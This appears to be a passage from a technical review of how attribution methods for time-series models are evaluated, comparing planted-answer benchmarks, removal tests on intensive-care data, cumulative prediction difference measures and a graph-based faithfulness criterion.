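- **State.** A hidden state switches between two values over 200 steps. The label depends on one feature in one state and on another feature in the other. The planted answer is the relevant feature at the moment the state changes.
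- **Switch.** Three hidden states work in the same way, but each usually lasts longer, and the features vary smoothly.

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT, a method that averages a reading's effect over several later predictions. They added a delayed-spike version of the test, in which the label changes two steps after the spike.

The usual score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Observations with credit above a threshold are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged observations that are in the planted answer, and recall is the share of the planted answer that is flagged. Lowering the threshold traces the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of all observations that are in the planted answer.

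When only one observation is right, the score drops sharply if that observation isn't ranked first. Leung and colleagues calculate that a sequence scores 1 if the right observation ranks first and 1/(2r) if it ranks lower, at position r, so second place scores 0.25 and fourth place scores 0.125. The more common AUROC, the chance that a right observation outranks a wrong one, would be 0.987 for fourth place among 240 observations and would hide the difference from first place.

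The table gives the AUPRC from the two papers.

| Dataset | Year of test | FIT | IG | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 2020 | 0.866 | 0.671 | – |
| Spike | 2021 | 0.803 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| Delayed spike | 2021 | 0.002 | 0.421 | 0.996 |
| State | 2020 | 0.171 | 0.041 | – |
| State | 2021 | 0.230 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
| Switch | 2020 | 0.159 | 0.045 | – |

These early results on small recurrent networks are mainly of historical interest. Each paper's own method did well on the data it introduced. Between the papers, IG's score on spikes fell from 0.671 to 0.378, while the score of DeepLIFT, a backward rule related to LRP, rose from 0.520 to 0.887. The two teams trained different networks, and both methods describe the network they run on, so some of the change may reflect real differences between the networks. Either way, a gap of 0.3 between two methods in one paper may not hold after retraining.

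The results also depend on how the scores are computed. In the 2021 test, FIT ranked the spike first in almost every sequence (its average rank was 1.02), yet its AUPRC was only 0.80, probably because AUPRC pools observations from all sequences and so also penalises credits whose scale varies between sequences. The mask method Dynamask, which produces many tied credits, had the highest score in the 2021 state test, 0.278, but its score falls to 0.038 under another standard way of computing the area.

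### The planted answer already takes a side

On the state data, Tonekaboni and colleagues found that gradient methods often credited the right feature but kept crediting it for as long as the state lasted. This counts as an error under their planted answer, which marks only the moment of change. But the label at every step depends on that feature's current value, so a good model has to use the feature at every step.

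Jang and colleagues test TIMING, their variant of IG, on the same kind of data, but they mark the relevant feature at every step. On the switch data, IG scores 0.918 for precision averaged over thresholds and FIT scores 0.522. When only the changes were marked, FIT scored 0.159 and IG scored 0.045. The two measures aren't identical, but the reversal is expected from the definitions, because FIT credits observations that shift the prediction, while IG credits observations that support its current level.

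In the delayed spike data, unlike the state data, the planted answer is the cause, and the prediction changes two steps after it. Prediction differences computed on the same model would credit the later step and fail as FIT does, although they would correctly identify when the prediction changed.

Jang and colleagues add that a network isn't guaranteed to use the evidence that the designers planted. Tonekaboni and colleagues kept the spike task simple for this reason, and their network reached an AUROC of 0.99 on it. The network had therefore probably learned the intended rule, but high accuracy alone can't rule out a different one.

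*xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package, makes planted tests easier to standardise. It adds a localised pattern to a background signal and records where the pattern lies. That location is still the wrong answer key for past-only credits. Suppose the pattern covers steps 40 to 60, but its first five steps are enough to identify the class. A good prefix predictor reaches full confidence by step 45, so the remaining steps should get no credit, yet they would be scored as misses.

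The spike, state and switch benchmarks record only locations. A fairer answer key for past-only credits would give the change in the ideal forecast at each step. Anyone who can simulate the data can estimate this change by generating many continuations of each prefix and averaging the outcomes. We can calculate it exactly for the three coins.

### Removing the inputs that rank highest

In real data, the important observations aren't known in advance, so researchers remove the ones a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. Tonekaboni and colleagues did this for a model that predicts death from 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. Removing each patient's top 50 observations lowered the model's AUROC by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.056 with IG's. However, they selected patients whose predicted risk had changed greatly,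 which suits a method like FIT that is designed to score changes.

Jang and colleagues object that a fall in accuracy also depends on the true labels. If a model relies on a misleading input, removing it makes the model more accurate, so an explanation that correctly identifies the input gets a bad score. Measuring the change in the prediction avoids this problem.

Correlated time points are a harder problem. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80, 120, 118, 121, 90 and 88 in successive hours, and a method ranks the 120 highest. Replacing that reading with 80 achieves little, because the next two readings still show the fast heart rate. Leung and colleagues compare three ways of masking more than the flagged reading:

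- **END** replaces every reading of that feature from the flagged one to the end of the record. In the example, all five later values become 80.
- **STD** stops when the feature has moved more than one standard deviation from the flagged value. If the standard deviation is 15, it replaces 120, 118 and 121 and leaves the 90 in place.
- **STD-BAL** applies STD to one flagged reading after another until it has masked a fixed number of readings, so that every method loses the same amount of data.

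END favours methods that flag early readings, because flagging a reading at hour 5 of 48 masks 44 values and flagging one at hour 47 masks two. IG mostly flagged recent hours, perhaps because gradients in a recurrent network fade with distance. With END and 50 flagged readings per patient, the AUROC of 0.81 fell by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for IG. Under the other two strategies, the gradient methods ranked differently relative to FIT and the two occlusion methods. WinIT ranked first under all three strategies, though the drop in AUROC it produced shrank to 0.076 under STD.

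Masking equal amounts isn't neutral either. Leung and colleagues note that it removes a smaller share of information spread over many time steps than of information concentrated in a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a similar concern for language models. A method may get a worse removal score merely because its credits lead to a different amount of information being removed, so the paper normalises for the expected loss. Leung and colleagues recommend using several masking strategies, which at least shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of strategy.

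### When positive and negative credits cancel

Removing many inputs at once can also let positive and negative effects cancel, a separate fault that Jang and colleagues identified in 2025. Suppose a risk score is 0.4 plus the effects of four readings, +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1, so the prediction is 0.6. One method correctly ranks the two large effects highest, while another ranks the two small ones highest. Removing the first method's top two readings leaves the prediction at 0.6, but removing the second method's top two lowers it to 0.4, so the test favors the method with the wrong ranking.

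| Top two readings | Prediction after removing both | Change | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| +0.1 and +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Judged by the overall change, the worse ranking wins, because the large effects cancel. Jang and colleagues therefore remove readings one after another and add up the size of every move. If x₍ₖ₎ is the input after the removal of the k highest-ranked readings, the cumulative prediction difference is

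CPD = ‖F(x₍₀₎) − F(x₍₁₎)‖ + ‖F(x₍₁₎) − F(x₍₂₎)‖ + … + ‖F(x₍K₋₁₎) − F(x₍K₎)‖,

where ‖·‖ adds the absolute changes over all classes. (With two classes, this doubles the figures in the last column.) A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked readings first, and there a small total is better.

Changing the measure reverses some results on MIMIC-III. Comprehensiveness, an older measure, is the average fall in the model's confidence when the top readings are removed together. With the top 20% removed, the mask method ExtremalMask scored 0.234 and IG scored 0.001. On CPD with 50 readings, IG scored higher, at 0.342 compared with 0.204 for ExtremalMask. Jang and colleagues also found that IG could get the best score on an older test if readings were ranked by signed credit instead of by the size of the credit. With 10% of readings removed, 85.5% of predictions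 kept their class under the signed ranking, compared with 97.4% under the ranking by size and 93.0% for ExtremalMask.

CPD has its own loophole, since a ranking that alternates between positive and negative effects can inflate it. Suppose a model's output is the sigmoid of the sum of four effects, +3, +3, −3 and −3, so the prediction starts at 0.5. Removing the effects in alternating order moves the prediction between 0.5 and 0.05 four times, for a total of 1.81. Removing the same four effects with both positive ones first gives a total of only 1.00, because the second and third removals barely change a prediction that is already near zero. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that methods should not use signs to order the effects.

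### Tests for explanations of change

For live risk scores, Kim and colleagues apply CPD and CPP in *Delta-XAI* to the change between two predictions, and they replace removed readings with the last known values. They add several measures:

- AUPD averages CPD over the removal of 1, 2, … up to K readings, so it rewards a method that puts the most influential readings at the very top.
- MPD first averages each reading's credits over the predictions made around its time, and then computes the same total as CPD.
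- The correlation compares the size of each credit with the change that removing the reading causes, for the top K and bottom K readings.

The table shows results for a model that predicts death within 24 hours on MIMIC-III, with K = 50 and one hour between predictions. All figures except the correlations are multiplied by 1,000. SWING is the paper's own variant of IG.

| Method | CPD (high is good) | AUPD (high) | MPD (high) | CPP (low) | Correlation (high) |
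|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.9 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 12.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 0.21 |
| IG | 13.4 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 33.6 | 0.17 |
| Dynamask | 11.7 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| FIT | 3.4 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.06 |

SWING leads on every measure except MPD. WinIT's lead there fits its design, because it too averages over later predictions.

The CPP column shows that, for all 14 existing methods Kim and colleagues tested, removing the 50 lowest-ranked readings changed the result more than removing the 50 highest-ranked. Only SWING passes this basic test. Mismatched baselines could explain much of the other methods' failure. The test replaces a reading with the previous value, whereas IG here compares it with zero. IG therefore credits a high but steady reading, even though replacing it changes nothing. It gives no credit to a reading that has just returned to zero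 from a high value, even though replacing it brings the high value back. SWING uses the patient's previous windows as baselines, so it makes nearly the same comparison as the test, which partly explains its lead.

SWING's lead also shrinks over longer intervals. For changes over 24 hours, CPD was 58.8 for TIMING, 45.8 for IG and 41.1 for SWING, although SWING still had the lowest CPP by a wide margin.

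On delayed spikes, WinIT had the highest CPD of the six methods, 427, but a correlation of −0.02. Its AUPD was only 115, while SWING had an AUPD of 252 and a CPD of 318. A high CPD with a low AUPD means that the prediction moved mostly late in the removal, so WinIT must have ranked influential readings low in its top 50. Its CPP, 398, was almost as large as its CPD. WinIT had found the planted spike nearly perfectly in the test by Leung and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues applied it to the change between predictions instead, with other networks and a window of 40 steps.

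Three tests on MIMIC-III with 50 removed readings show how far the choice of test can move a method.

| Test | WinIT | FIT | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, END masking | 0.099 | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| CPD of the prediction, zeros as replacements | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.342 |
| CPD of the change, last values as replacements (× 1,000) | 19.6 | 3.4 | 13.4 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. WinIT beats IG by a factor of five in the first row, loses by a factor of 17 in the second and wins again in the third. The networks and prediction tasks also differ somewhat, so the choice of test doesn't explain all the variation in these results.

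### Averages that hide differences

A removal test can also work for one class and fail for another. Suppose a model distinguishes flat signals from signals with a bump, and the test removes time steps by flattening them. Flattening the bump changes the prediction, so a good explanation of the bump class gets a high score. But every explanation of the flat class gets a low score, because flattening part of a flat signal changes nothing.

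*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found effects of this kind across four datasets and five attribution methods. The strategies for replacing values that gave the strongest overall results often had the largest differences between classes, and the best strategy varied with the dataset and the network. The paper recommends evaluating single cases with several replacement strategies aimed at different classes. In a hospital where most patients survive, an overall average mainly describes the survivors, so it makes sense to report results separately for the patients who died.

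*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) compares removal tests with planted answers class by class on synthetic series. The two need not agree, because removal tests measure whether the model relies on a region, while planted answers measure whether the credits locate the pattern. In the bump example, the model's evidence for "flat" is the absence of a bump anywhere, so that evidence has no location.

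Results also vary between networks. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compared a new method with IG on five clinical models, scoring each method by how far predictions fell as its top-ranked inputs were altered. The new method scored higher on four models, including one where it scored 0.097 and IG scored 0.049. IG scored higher on the fifth, with 0.067 against 0.016.

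A clear average advantage is weak evidence that any single explanation is faithful. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested 30 series drawn at random from about 175,000. On average, deleting inputs in order of credit damaged the forecasts more than deleting them at random (p < 0.001), but the standard deviation of this advantage between series was about as large as its mean. If the advantages follow a normal distribution, the credits do worse than a random order in roughly one series in six. The paper therefore claims only that the method is faithful across a population of series.

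### A criterion based on graphs

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, argues that output changes are the wrong thing to test. It draws an arrow from an input to the forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is faithful if its average credits exceed a threshold for exactly those inputs that have an arrow. This leads to two conditions:

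- Two models that agree on every record that can occur must get the same credits.
- An input without an arrow must get zero credit.

In the main example, the second reading partly repeats the first, x₂ = δx₁ + noise. Model A outputs βx₂. Model B outputs βx₂ + γx₁, so only B has an arrow from the first reading. The proof scores the first reading by

E | E[f | x₁] − E[f] |,

which is the average size of the first prediction difference for an ideal prefix predictor. The argument therefore applies directly to past-only credits. If m is the average distance of x₁ from its mean, the score is |βδ|·m for A and |βδ + γ|·m for B. With γ = −2βδ the scores are equal, and no threshold can separate the two models.

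The algebra is correct, but the credits tie because the absolute value discards their sign. The signed credit is βδ times the deviation of x₁ from its mean in model A, and the negative of that in model B. The signed credits would therefore reveal that a high first reading raises the forecast in one model and lowers it in the other.

Model A doesn't use the first reading, but the reading still gets credit because it helps to predict the second. Conversely, the first reading can get zero credit even though model B uses it. When γ = −βδ, B outputs only β times the noise, so the first reading doesn't help to predict the output when it arrives. Prediction differences from an ideal predictor thus satisfy the condition about records that can occur, but in both cases they fail the condition about arrows.

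Defenders of past-only credits can reply that an arrow depends on what the first reading adds to the complete record, which includes a second reading that nobody knows when the first arrives. The equivalent requirement for past-only credits is that a step gets zero if it adds no information about the output beyond what earlier steps provided. Prediction differences meet this requirement. The arrows are still better for an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden input.

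The paper's case against other methods is weaker than its title suggests. According to one theorem, Shapley values give the first reading credit in model A however they fill in unknown inputs. But in the paper's own experiment, a standard Shapley method gives that reading 0.00. This is the correct result with random baselines, because model A doesn't respond to that input. The theorem holds only when unknown inputs are filled in using conditional expectations.

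In another example, the second reading is an exact multiple of the first. Once either reading is known, the other adds nothing, so the definition removes both arrows, though the paper draws one from the second reading. Both readings would then have to get zero credit even though the forecast varies with them, which no complete method can allow. This is a known problem with duplicate inputs.

The evidence for better alternatives is also thin. The paper describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as closest to meeting its conditions, yet FIT and WinIT gave 0.00 to the first reading in model B, where the arrow exists. Dynamask gave it 0.01, which counts as a success, but another method's 0.01 in model A counts as a failure. Neither score has an error margin. All three methods produce one number per input, but the paper's abstract attributes the problem more to how existing methods compute their scores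 than to their use of single numbers. The paper proposes recording influence by source variable, target variable and delay, but does not specify how to compute entries that satisfy both conditions.

### What deleting an input can measure

A removal test on a finished sequence can't fairly rank past-only methods against retrospective ones. Replacing the first toss with its average, ½, lowers the output by 1 in (1, 1, 1) but doesn't change it in (1, 1, 0). A past-only method has to give the first toss the same credit in both sequences, so it can't match both effects.

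Its best possible estimate is the average of the two effects, ½, which equals the prediction difference because the coins are independent. When one input predicts another, the prediction difference can be far from the average effect. In the blood test example, the abnormal morning result got a credit of 0.4, but deleting it changes nothing because the model ignores it.

The replacement value can also determine which attribution method scores best. For (1, 1, 0), IG with a zero baseline ranks the second coin highest, while prediction differences rank the third coin highest because it lowered the forecast from 2 to 1.

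| Ranking | Top coin | Change if 0 replaces it | Change if ½ replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | Second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction differences | Third | 0 | 1 |

IG scores better when coins are replaced with zeros, because the third coin is already 0, and prediction differences score better when coins are replaced with averages. Neither result shows which method is more faithful, since the example contains no error and both sets of credits are correct by their own definitions.

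A test that suits past-only credits would remove an observation while it is still the newest and measure the effect on the prediction at that moment. This works for methods like FIT and DeltaSHAP, which divide a step's credit among several measurements, because the test can show that they credited the wrong measurements. For prediction differences, removing the whole newest step returns the previous forecast, so the test would compare each credit with itself. Any error in these credits would come from the forecast, and only the checks on calibration and on predictable credits would find it.
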